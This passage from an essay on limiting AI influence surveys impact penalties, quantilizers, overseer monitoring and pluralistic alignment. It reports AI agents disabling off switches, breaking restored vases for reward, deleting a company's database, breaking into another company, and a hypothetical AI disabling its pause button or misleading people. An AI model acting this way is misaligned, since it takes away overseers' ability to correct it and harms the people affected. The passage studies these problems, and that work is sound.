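Coordination is difficult because everyone would like the others to pay. In this model, a person who kept their $10,000 while everyone else contributed would have a utility of about 755. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this. One stubborn person can block a contract that needs everyone's signature, and if 90% is enough, each person can hope that the others will sign without them. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute.

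Forethought therefore favours distributing power widely under a government that can tax people to fund shared goods that voters choose. Nozick would have objected that this government would also tax people who don't value those goods. His minimal state protects people from force and fraud but doesn't make them pay for other people's ideals. Someone who agrees with him about property may have to accept a universe full of self-simulations that nearly everyone regrets.

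The result also depends on whether people give more when each dollar does more good. Many people today seem to give away a fixed fraction of their income regardless. If they keep doing this, coordination won't change how much they give.

Sharing power more widely can even reduce spending on the shared good. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources. Each person values the first unit they keep at 1 and any further units they keep at nothing, while each unit spent on the shared good is worth 0.005 to everyone. A single owner would keep 1 unit and spend 999 on the shared good. A hundred coordinated owners would each keep 1 unit, because if they all gave it up, the extra 100 units of spending would be worth only 0.5 to each of them, so they would spend 900 on the shared good.

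A good that everyone wants may also not be worth having. People might coordinate to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or to leave huge regions of space empty. Some people might prefer smaller coalitions. A nationalist who values his country's benefit a hundred times as much as a universal good would rather coordinate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide.

Forethought describes another possible route called "evidential cooperation in large worlds". If the universe contains huge numbers of people who make decisions as you do, your choice is evidence about theirs. Giving a dollar to something you all value suggests that they are giving too, so even a dictator might have a reason to contribute, and nobody could gain by letting the others pay. But this works only for people who accept that reasoning and think distant strangers decide enough like them. The essay's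 writers disagree about how much difference it would make.

### Cruelty inside someone's share

If people can do as they like with their own galaxies, some might torture the minds they create there. Carlsmith thinks owning a backyard gives nobody the right to do this, and the same must be true of owning a galaxy. Nozick's right to leave doesn't help the victims, because a digital mind can't emigrate if its owner controls the computer it runs on.

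We might try to protect the victims of cruel owners through moral trade. If an owner cares only a little about torturing his creations, people who care a great deal about preventing it could pay him to stop. But then others could profit by threatening to start torturing theirs. Banning cruelty before any trading begins would protect the victims and remove one of the most effective threats.

Enforcing a ban across space would be extremely difficult. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that news of a crime in another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive, and that galaxies may be easy to defend, so outsiders might be unable to stop it. Even very rare crimes would happen somewhere. If people settled a billion galaxies with a million star systems in each, and only one system in a trillion became a place of vast suffering, there would still be a thousand such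 systems.

Forethought takes its proposed solution from a supplement to *AI 2040*. Every spacecraft that leaves to found a colony would carry a superintelligent guard, which would always remain more powerful than the colonists. The guard would stop them from seizing other people's space, building weapons that could destroy the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale, but would otherwise let them govern themselves. Every new spacecraft they launched would have to carry a copy of the guard.

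The guards would have to watch large factories, check any new superintelligence and inspect how people used their computers. Forethought accepts that this would reduce privacy and that a fault shared by all the guards could be disastrous. If the rules were too strict and too hard to change, they could also prevent moral progress everywhere. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guards could enforce only a narrow set of rules.

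A narrow set of rules would also miss many victims. A ban on astronomical suffering, for example, wouldn't cover someone who tortured a thousand digital minds in his basement. To find him, the guard would have to inspect even small computers, understand what was happening inside them, and know what counts as cruelty. According to a reader's comment on *AI 2040*, the same supplement concedes that even an advanced AI might need to think carefully about exactly what counts as torture or slavery. Carlsmith adds that our ideas about consciousness may be too confused for us to know which minds matter, and he would rather protect too many than too few.

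Even with narrow rules, the colonists would live under a power they couldn't overthrow, which is what republican philosophers mean by domination. Forethought suggests that the guards could take new instructions from legitimate authorities, so that people could change the rules by voting. The guards might also switch themselves off once the expansion of space had carried galaxies too far apart to affect each other. That would end the domination, and distance would still keep a disaster in one galaxy from spreading to the rest, but nobody would then protect the victims of a cruel owner.

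People would have to decide all this before the first spacecraft left, because they might never catch up with colonists who had gone without a guard. Forethought favours delaying settlement until people have thought carefully about the rules. By Bostrom's estimates, even waiting several centuries would waste very little, provided nobody left early.

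## Can an AI be built to limit its own influence?

The guards on those spacecraft would be tolerable only if they kept to a narrow set of rules. Every argument for restraint likewise depends on our being able to build a powerful AI that leaves other people's affairs alone. Researchers have tried two main approaches. One subtracts a penalty from the AI's score when it changes the world too much, and the other stops the AI from always choosing the action that scores highest.

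### A price on changing the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from the difficulty of listing everything a powerful AI shouldn't do. An AI told to filter spam might shut down the internet. If we forbid that, it may find something else that we forgot to forbid. They propose penalising the AI for any large effect, so that its utility function becomes

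*U* = *u* − *μR*.

Here *u* scores success at the task, *R* measures the AI's impact, and *μ* sets how heavily impact counts. *u* has an upper limit but *R* has none, so success can't outweigh an enormous impact.

To measure an AI's impact, we need a baseline world to compare the actual one with. Armstrong and Levinstein use a world in which the AI was never turned on. They imagine sending the "on" signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that the AI can estimate what would happen if the signal failed. The AI considers millions or billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* could be the largest difference that the AI's presence makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that no AI could take over the world without affecting some of them.

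Because *R* compares probabilities, it barely penalises the AI for effects it couldn't have predicted. Suppose the AI gives a capricious voter apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits, and partly because of this he votes for Alice, who wins a very close election. If the AI couldn't have predicted the result, the breakfast hardly changed her chances, so the penalty is tiny.

For example, suppose an AI that makes paperclips can run a small workshop, which gives *u* = 0.9 and *R* = 0.001, or seize the world's factories, which gives *u* = 1 and *R* = 0.9. Doing nothing scores 0.

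| *μ* | Score for the workshop | Score for seizing factories | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | Seizes factories |
| 100 | 0.80 | −89 | Runs the workshop |
| 1,000 | −0.10 | −899 | Nothing |

Any *μ* between about 0.11 and 900 gives the result we want. To find a good value, we might start with a *μ* so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein don't think this is especially safe, because the AI could go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

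This could happen if even modest actions have large effects. People might talk about the AI's workshop, and their reactions might influence economic policy and the development of other AIs. If that raised the workshop's impact to 0.85, the AI would do nothing until *μ* fell to about 1.11 and would then seize the factories, so no value of *μ* would make it choose the workshop.

A low-impact AI would also refuse to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, because saving everyone has an enormous impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using two AIs that each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser. Each acts as if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss and supplying one correct coordinate would change very little. When both supply correct coordinates, the laser hits the asteroid.

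They also worry that the AI calculates *R* from its own predictions. If it can modify itself, it might change the part that makes those predictions, which would change what the penalty measures.

### Compared with what?

A badly chosen baseline can make a cautious AI do harm. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues showed this in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), using learning agents in small grid worlds. Each agent earned a reward for its task, minus a penalty for the difference between the current state of the world and a baseline.

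In one environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent's task doesn't involve the sushi, and it can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. But if the baseline is the environment's starting state, the person eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change. With most versions of the penalty, the agent took the dish off the belt.

A powerful AI with this baseline would constantly interfere with people to keep things as they are, even though its designers wanted restraint. It would have a reason to stop you from demolishing your own house or publishing your diary, because nobody could reverse those choices.

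We could instead compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person would have eaten the sushi in that case, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But this baseline can lead an AI to undo its own good work. In another of the grid worlds, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase before it falls off the end of a belt and breaks. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, it counts as a departure from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. Many of the agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back. An AI that cured a patient might similarly have a reason to let her die once it had its reward.

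Krakovna and colleagues avoid this with a "stepwise" baseline, which compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so breaking it no longer brings the world closer to the baseline. To catch actions that cause harm later, such as putting a vase on a belt that will drop it, they also compare how the two worlds would develop if the agent did nothing from then on.

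| Baseline | What the agent compares the world with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting state** | The world when it began | It takes away the sushi |
| **Inaction** | The world if it had never acted | It rescues the vase, then breaks it |
| **Stepwise inaction** | The world if it had skipped its latest action | It ignores harm that inaction would also cause |

The last problem arises when doing nothing is dangerous. If an AI is driving along a winding road, doing nothing means crashing. It then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better baseline here, but admit it is hard to define one that works for every task. The AI that had run a country's hospitals for thirty years raises the same problem, because switching it off would harm its patients. The designers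 would have to decide what people are entitled to expect from the AI, and they can't find that out by measuring how much the world changes.

### Closing off possibilities

The designers also have to choose how to measure the difference between the world and the baseline. One simple measure is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. But any irreversible action brings this penalty to its maximum, so the agent is penalised no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

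Relative reachability counts how many possibilities the agent has closed off. If *s* is the current state, *b* is the baseline and *N* is the number of possible states, the penalty is

(1/*N*) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0),

where *R*(*b*; *x*) measures how easily the agent could reach state *x* from the baseline, and the sum covers every *x*. In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the agent could ever get there and 0 if it couldn't.

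Suppose an agent has to push a box out of its way, and from the baseline it could reach all ten possible states. If it pushes the box to the right, it can still reach nine, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.1. If it pushes the box into a corner, where the box will be stuck, the agent can reach only four, and the penalty is 0.6. The simpler measure would give a penalty of 1 both times. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with the simpler measure took the shortest route and pushed the box into the corner, while agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer route that avoided this.

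The formula penalises losing possibilities but not gaining them. In a test with an off switch, agents with this kind of penalty and the inaction baseline disabled the switch, which let them finish their task. Agents penalised for gains as well as losses left the switch alone, but such a penalty can also discourage useful changes.

Relative reachability isn't practical outside very simple worlds, since the agent has to work out how to get from every state to every other. It also treats all states alike unless someone weights them, even though people care much more about keeping some possibilities open than others.

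### Keeping other goals achievable

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) looks at goals instead of individual states. The designers choose some extra goals, which can be random, and penalise the agent for changing how well it could achieve them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the agent's reward for taking action *a* in state *s* as

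*R*ᴀᴜᴘ(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − (*λ*/*n*) Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

*R* is the reward for the task itself, *λ* is the strength of the penalty and *n* is the number of extra goals. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how much of extra goal *i* the agent could expect to achieve from now on if it started with action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step.

Suppose a factory robot has two extra goals. After doing nothing, it could score 10 on one and 6 on the other. If *λ* = 0.5, its choices might look like this:

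| Action | Task reward | Achievable on the extra goals | Average change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 and 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Assemble parts carefully | 5 | 10 and 5.8 | 0.1 | 4.95 |
| Work faster but wreck the conveyor belt | 6 | 4 and 1 | 5.5 | 3.25 |
| Seize the factory next door | 10 | 50 and 40 | 37 | −8.5 |

Seizing the other factory would help with both extra goals, but AUP penalises a large gain in power just as it penalises a large loss.

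Random goals can be useful because people often specify what they want by trial and error. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence (2022)* argues that an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the correct one, even though nobody has told it which one that is. A robot's owners can still correct their instructions if it leaves the conveyor belt intact, but a robot that wrecks the belt will be worse at almost anything they later ask of it.

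Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, a video game based on the Game of Life, the grid of cells described at the beginning. *SafeLife 1.0 (2019)*, which introduced the game, described side effects as "a large and unsolved problem". Agents earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red ones, but none for leaving green patterns alone. The researchers measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. They compared AUP with an ordinary learning agent with no penalty.

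| Task | Side effects with AUP, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a simple world | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red patterns | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of the ordinary agent's |

The agent's one extra goal was generated automatically. A neural network learned to compress the game's screen into a single number, and the goal was to make that number as large as possible. Adding more goals should have made the penalty more informative, but agents with four or eight did worse, and Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why. When they set the penalty's weight, *λ*, too high, the agent stopped moving.

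They also tried penalising every change from the starting state. This protected the green cells better than AUP in two of the worlds where nothing else moved, but the agent earned less reward. In the world where new cells kept appearing, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

These results are encouraging for a simple agent in a game, but they may not carry over to an AI that could reorganise the world. AUP measures only what the agent itself can achieve, and Turner and colleagues note that it could miss effects far from the agent. This problem could get worse as AIs become more powerful, so AUP may protect people least from the AIs most able to harm them. For example, if an AI could rebuild any house within an hour, demolishing yours would hardly change what it could achieve, so AUP would barely penalise it, even though you might mind very much.

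Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed the field in *Low-impact agency* and considered a formal definition of low impact still elusive. Part of the difficulty is that impact in the ordinary sense depends on what people care about. Moving every atom in the president slightly to the left would matter very little, while removing one pill from her medicine would matter a great deal. A measure that leaves out what people care about will sometimes get such comparisons wrong, but designers who could specify everything people care about would have less need for the measure.

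### A penalty that adjusts itself

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, build on AUP but replace the extra goals with a panel of overseers, which can be weaker AIs. The overseers score each action that the main AI proposes. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and their scores for a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. Nobody has to guess the right strength *λ* in advance, because the system changes it after every action:

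new *λ* = old *λ* + *η*(*ℓ* − *α*).

Here *ℓ* is the harm the action did, from 0 to 1, *α* is the average harm the designers will accept, and *η* sets the size of each adjustment to *λ*. If *α* = 0.05 and *η* = 0.3, a fully harmful action raises *λ* by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel out one fully harmful action, so the long-run rate of harm settles at no more than about one in twenty. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm can exceed *α* only by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the number of actions grows, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

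The researchers tried this on 300 real programming problems. An AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote three solutions to each. For about half of the problems, they secretly instructed it to put a security flaw in the most thorough solution. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then reviewed each solution ten times, seeing only a few files from the project.

| How the system chose a solution | Flawed solutions chosen | Problems solved |
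|---|---|---|
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Penalty with a 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Penalty with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the least thorough | 0% | 12.0% |

The penalty hit the 5% target exactly, but the system lost most of the gains from thoroughness. The most thorough solutions solved 17 percentage points more problems than the least thorough, and the system kept only 2.3 of those points. The loss was smaller in a text adventure where the AI could lie, steal or betray people to get ahead. With a 15% target, the rate of ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the AI earned about as much reward as before.

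Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It becomes stricter after something goes wrong, which doesn't help if the first failure destroys the world. Their proof also assumes that the cautious alternative is always harmless and that the system can observe how much harm each action did. An AI in charge of a hospital might have no harmless alternative, and the damage from an action might take years to appear.

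### Why "good enough" can be dangerous

Instead of adding a penalty, we could weaken the AI's drive to maximise. A satisficer accepts any action that scores above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 95% chance of painting a car pink. Painting it by hand gives a 99% chance, while building a powerful maximiser to paint it might give 99.9%. Both options pass, and the satisficer's rule includes no preference for painting by hand.

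The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarises an alternative from Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. Her "quantilizer" starts with a range of ordinary actions, weighted, for example, by how likely a person would be to take them. It ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, such as the best tenth when *q* = 0.1.

We can work out how much harm this could do, even if we don't know which actions are harmful:

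1. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that a person takes action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer takes it.
2. The quantilizer never takes an action outside the top fraction. Inside it, the ordinary probabilities add up to only *q*, so it divides them by *q* to make them add up to 1. (If an action straddles the cut-off, the quantilizer gives it less than this.) So *Q*(*a*) is never more than *D*(*a*)/*q*.
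3. Let *h*(*a*) be the harm from action *a*, which is never negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is Σ *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*), which is at most Σ *D*(*a*)*h*(*a*)/*q*.
4. Since Σ *D*(*a*)*h*(*a*) is the expected harm from ordinary behaviour, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the ordinary level.

Suppose a person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, and the utilities of ordinary actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

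| *q* | Limit on expected harm | Highest chance of disaster | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (acts like the person) | Ordinary level | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 times ordinary | 1 in 100,000 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times ordinary | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9995 |

In this example, most of the benefit comes from lowering *q* to 0.1. Lowering it further to 0.001 adds less than 0.05 to the average utility but allows a hundred times as much harm. A strict maximiser would take the disastrous action every time if that action had the highest score.

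The same limit addresses the worry about satisficers. If only one in a million ordinary plans involves building a maximiser, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 will choose such a plan at most one time in 100,000. But the limit helps only while such plans are unusual. People already give many tasks to AI agents, and a quantilizer that copied them would too.

A quantilizer's protection comes entirely from the range of ordinary actions it picks from. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power (2022)* studies decision rules including a quantilizer that gives every available option the same starting probability. If most of the high-scoring options involve seizing resources, picking at random among them offers little safety. Using human behaviour instead helps only if humans behave well. For a quantilizer built in ancient Rome, owning slaves would have been an ordinary action, and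 the bound would have allowed it to do up to ten times as much harm as a typical Roman.

The guarantee also weakens when a quantilizer makes many decisions in a row. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular steps on ten separate days. With *q* = 0.1, each step could become ten times as likely, so the whole sequence could become 10¹⁰ times as likely. Choosing one complete plan at the start avoids this multiplication, but then the quantilizer can't revise its plan each day.

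Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers that learned from recordings of people playing three games. In one, the aim was to make a hopping robot travel as far as possible without falling, but the AI's stated goal was to make it lean forward. A maximiser made the robot lean so far that it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three games. Compared with agents that copied the human players, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did much better in the hopping game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. Carey also shows that if the stated goal underrates some actions instead of overrating them, either copying people or maximising offers a better guarantee than quantilizing.

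A participant in a discussion in Forethought's newsletter says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. The participant proposes giving AIs diminishing returns to resources, so that they avoid risky bids for power. Suppose an AI's utility is the square root of its resources, and it can accept 100 units for cooperating or take a 5% chance of seizing 10,000. Cooperating gives it a utility of 10, and rebelling gives it an expected utility of only 5. If it valued every unit equally, it would rebel, because the gamble is worth 500 units on average. A reader objects that such an AI would rebel only once it was almost certain to win, so people would get no warning. The reply is that people could also pay AIs for evidence that they or other AIs are misaligned.

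### Making restraint the main aim

Some people want restraint to replace alignment as the main aim of AI safety. They call an AI restrained if it has no scope-sensitive goals, either as ends or as means. Such an AI might try to cure cancer or prevent a war, but it wouldn't try to maximise profit or spread its operators' values across the galaxy.

The argument for restraint draws on the fragility of value, which means that any single set of values that dominated the future would probably not be yours. Trying to make your own values dominate is also dangerous because an error might give the AI the opposite of the goal you intended. Restrained AIs would gain little from taking over, so many different values could survive and keep changing. These AIs might still face unrestrained rivals, which is a separate problem.

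The most awkward objection involves two AIs. The first AI's task is to write a detailed plan for maximising profit and save it in a file, and it has finished once the file exists. The second AI's task is to carry out whatever plan is in the file. Each task looks limited, but together the two AIs do what a profit-maximiser would do.

A defender of restraint can reply that the second AI isn't really restrained, because following the plan means pursuing a scope-sensitive goal. To be restrained, it would have to recognise the plan's goal and refuse. But someone could divide the plan among a thousand AIs so that none of them saw enough of it to recognise the goal.

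We could try to stop the first AI with an impact penalty. A penalty that counts what others will do with the AI's work would stop it from writing the plan, but also from publishing a cure for cancer, because doctors everywhere would use it. If the penalty ignores what others do, the AI can do both. The two AIs that aimed the laser at the asteroid used this gap in the penalty for a good purpose. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but they describe this as a patch and don't claim to prove that nothing else can go wrong.

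Some cases are difficult even with only one AI. A plan to earn exactly 10¹⁰⁰ dollars has a finite target but would require far more wealth than the world contains. An AI asked for a cancer cure with the highest possible success rate always has a reason to run one more trial. So we can't tell whether a goal is restrained just by checking that it could in principle be completed. We also need to limit the resources and methods the AI may use, as in the earlier example of the single pink car.

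### Agents that exceed their scope

Several AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026 while working on fairly narrow tasks. They include the agent that deleted a company's database and the OpenAI model that broke into another company, both discussed earlier.

These cases suggest that giving an AI a modest goal isn't enough to keep it within bounds. They don't show how well an impact penalty or a quantilizer would have worked, since researchers have mostly tested those methods in games and small experiments.

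An impact penalty might have discouraged the agent from deleting the database and its backups, because the deletion left the company able to do much less. It would have been less useful against the agent that cancelled strangers' gym bookings, since one exercise class makes almost no difference to the state of the world. A quantilizer might not have stopped the OpenAI model's break-in. The model was taking a hacking test, and if it had chosen among actions that are ordinary for hackers, breaking into a computer would have been one of them.

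Impact is also different from authorisation. An AI could change almost nothing by reading your private letters without permission, and change a great deal by saving your life with your permission. To stay within its scope, it has to know who may authorise what. The customer at the gym could have authorised the agent to cancel her own booking but not anyone else's, and an AI can't distinguish the two by any measure of how much the world has changed.

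## Can an AI be built to defer to people who disagree?

An AI has to take a stranger into account to leave their gym booking alone, and measuring how much the world changes won't do that. It could instead protect what other people are able to do, represent what they think, or follow the rules we expect of anyone doing its job. Researchers have worked on all three approaches, and developers now give their models written rules that borrow from each.

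### Giving people more options

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that increases people's power to reach their goals without trying to find out what those goals are. They think people's goals change too much, and are too hard to infer from behaviour, for an AI to rely on its guesses. The AI considers a wide range of goals that a person might have and calculates the person's power in three steps:

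1. A goal is a set of possible states of the world, such as all those in which the person is outdoors. For each goal *g*, the AI estimates *V*(*g*), the probability that the person would reach it if they tried. The estimate allows for the person's own mistakes, other people's behaviour and the AI's plans.
2. The AI squares these probabilities and adds them up, so *X* = Σ *V*(*g*)².
3. The person's power is log₂ *X*, measured in bits.

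Someone who can choose with certainty between two outcomes has *X* = 2, which is 1 bit of power. With eight such outcomes, they would have 3 bits. If they can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two different possible outcomes, they can reach any of the four outcomes with a probability of ½, so *X* = 4 × ¼ = 1, which is 0 bits of power. Squaring the probabilities gives the AI a reason to make people's choices reliable as well as numerous.

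Heitzig and Potham tried this in a small simulation, where a locked door separated a person from the rest of a grid. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

An AI like this doesn't need a theory of the good life. It would have reason to make sure that Jim could listen to Mozart, but not to make him do it. It also wouldn't give him too many choices. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, calculate that the best number of options is about *e*^*β* − 1, where *β* measures how reliably the person picks the option they want. The AI would offer about six options if *β* = 2 and about 19 if *β* = 3. It would also sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying a command. For example, it would ask once in a simple case where the person gives the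 wrong order 10% of the time and loses little by waiting.

But this AI is still a global optimiser, only for people's power instead of happiness or beauty. It might rebuild a city its residents were fond of if the new one gave them more options. It also counts all goals alike, so being able to burn down a library adds as much to a person's power as being able to build one. Many of the goals we most object to involve controlling other people, and Heitzig and Potham say they haven't yet studied people's power over one another.

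### Whose power counts most?

Heitzig and Potham don't want the AI to concentrate power in a few hands, so they make it care more about people who have little. In their preferred version, the AI adds up 1/*X* for everyone and tries to keep the total low. Suppose Anna and Ben each have two certain options, and the AI could greatly expand Ben's choices by taking away one of Anna's:

| Anna's options | Ben's options | Total of 1/*X* |
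|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1.000001 |

However many options Ben gains, the total never gets back down to 1, so the AI won't take away Anna's last choice to give him more. Heitzig and Potham connect this with minimal individual rights, an idea close to Sen's minimal liberty.

However, Anna can lose this protection when a third person is involved. If Carl also starts with two options, the total is 1.5. Leaving Anna with only one option and giving Ben and Carl a million each reduces the total to just over 1, so the AI would do it.

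The AI could protect Anna from more people by adding up 1/*X*^*ξ*, where a higher *ξ* gives more weight to people with little power. Heitzig and Potham prove that if *k* is at most 2^*ξ* − 1, no gain to *k* other people who started with two options can make up for the loss of one person's last choice. To protect Anna from eight billion others, *ξ* would have to be about 33. But with *ξ* = 33, the AI would cut all eight billion to four options each if that was the only way to give Anna a third.

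This is the same difficulty as with the heretics whom the majority wanted to punish. If the AI gives modest weight to people's power, individuals remain exposed to large groups, but if the weight is very large, one person's small gain can outweigh heavy losses to everyone else. A rule against taking away a person's last choice would avoid both results, but it would be a limit on the AI's actions rather than part of the sum.

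Heitzig and Potham also expect that the AI would usually let people pause it, but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people who relied on its help would lose that help for good. If it was helping them a great deal, it might disable the pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about each other when this helped them reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure this would be bad, since the AI would do it only when it increased people's power overall. A republican would reply that the AI is the master of people who can't switch it off, however many options it gives them.

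### The person in the corner

Most assistants work for one user, and increasing that user's power may reduce somebody else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in small simulated rooms containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They measured each person's control by how much that person's next three moves affected where things ended up. An assistant "disempowered" the bystander if the bystander had less control than with an assistant that acted at random.

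Some assistants were trained to increase the user's control, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective gave any weight to the bystander. Each row of the table shows how often the bystander lost control across 100 randomly generated rooms.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's control | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
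| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box or freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

To explain the large difference in the last row, Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant inferring the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and stopped them by freezing the bystander. The other assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to do this. A more capable assistant can therefore be better or worse for bystanders, depending on its objective.

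In some rooms the bystander began in a corner, shut in by a box. The assistant learned to leave the box there because the user never needed to go to that corner. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. We defined imposition by comparing a person's options with those they would have had without any assistant. By that comparison, the assistant has failed to rescue the bystander but hasn't imposed on them. Freezing the bystander is an imposition by either comparison.

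These experiments don't test Heitzig and Potham's proposal, which counts everybody's power. Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that gave equal weight to the user and the bystander. Among 106 rooms where the one-sided assistant had harmed the bystander, the equal-weight assistant increased the bystander's control in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Somebody has to decide how much help users should give up for the sake of bystanders, and Yang and colleagues say there is no correct weighting.

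### One question and three kinds of answer

Researchers on "pluralistic alignment" start from people's views rather than their power. Developers often train language models, the systems behind chatbots, towards the average of many people's preferences. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that this treats disagreement as noise, and they describe three alternatives: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. The first is named after the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.

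Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate all three with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets. In their invented city, 50% of residents want many more, 30% want more with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | What a test should check |
|---|---|---|
| **Overton** | Explains all three positions | Whether it covers the reasonable views |
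| **Steerable** | Answers from a perspective it is given, such as putting people with limited mobility first | Whether it represents that perspective faithfully |
| **Distributional** | Gives the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time | Whether its answers match the residents' |

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that each kind of pluralism requires a difficult choice. For Overton pluralism, somebody must decide which answers are reasonable, and a bad decision can make a fringe view look as well supported as a sound one. Designers of a steerable model have to choose which perspectives to allow, and the model may reduce a group to a stereotype. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions as often as the population holds them, and it isn't obvious which population a chatbot with users worldwide should match.

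A model can also predict a population's overall preferences correctly while being wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size. In one, 80% of people prefer option A, and in the other, 20% do. A model that swaps the two percentages will still correctly predict that half of the population prefers A, but it will be wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

*POW* (2025) gave models tasks that revealed their political positions indirectly, and found that most seemed unable to express views from the authoritarian left or the liberal right. Another team built a benchmark that measures how many human viewpoints an answer covers. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), models that scored higher on it tended to be somewhat less politically neutral. So a bland centrist answer is a poor substitute for explaining what people disagree about. Training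 may help. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to teach a single small model to give several perspectives, whereas an earlier system combined many models.

Steerability can be hard to check from a model's answers alone. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how models made decisions on behalf of different organisations. In one field, models reached the right answers about equally often even though they differed greatly in how closely they followed an organisation's way of deciding. An organisation that checked only the answers couldn't have told which values a model was applying, and might have found out only when an unusual case came up.

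Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works in or near this field. They found studies of whether models match the answers of particular countries and social groups, but none that met their criteria for testing whether a model covers the range of views within one country or group. Without such tests, a model could present a single "Muslim view" or "French view" and still be judged pluralistic.

A more basic problem is that an AI can include several opinions in one answer, but it can't both open a street to cars and close it. If an AI ran the city's roads, Overton pluralism would help it write a fair consultation document, but it would still have to decide what to build. Under distributional pluralism, it would pick a policy by lottery. Under steerable pluralism, it would do what the person steering it wants, so it would defer to its operators and not to the people who disagree with them. The city could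 close some streets and leave others open, as when different communities settle different galaxies, but somebody would still have to decide which streets to close.

### Who wrote the options?

The residents in this example choose among three policies that somebody else wrote. One resident might think that each street should decide for itself, or care about one street because her mother sells fruit there. Mushkani (2026) argues in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* that a system can represent every opinion about a set of categories and still impose the categories. He calls this "ontological flattening". It happens when designers turn a disputed, local idea such as safety or belonging into a fixed label, lose track of the disagreement about it, and give the people affected no effective way to challenge the label.

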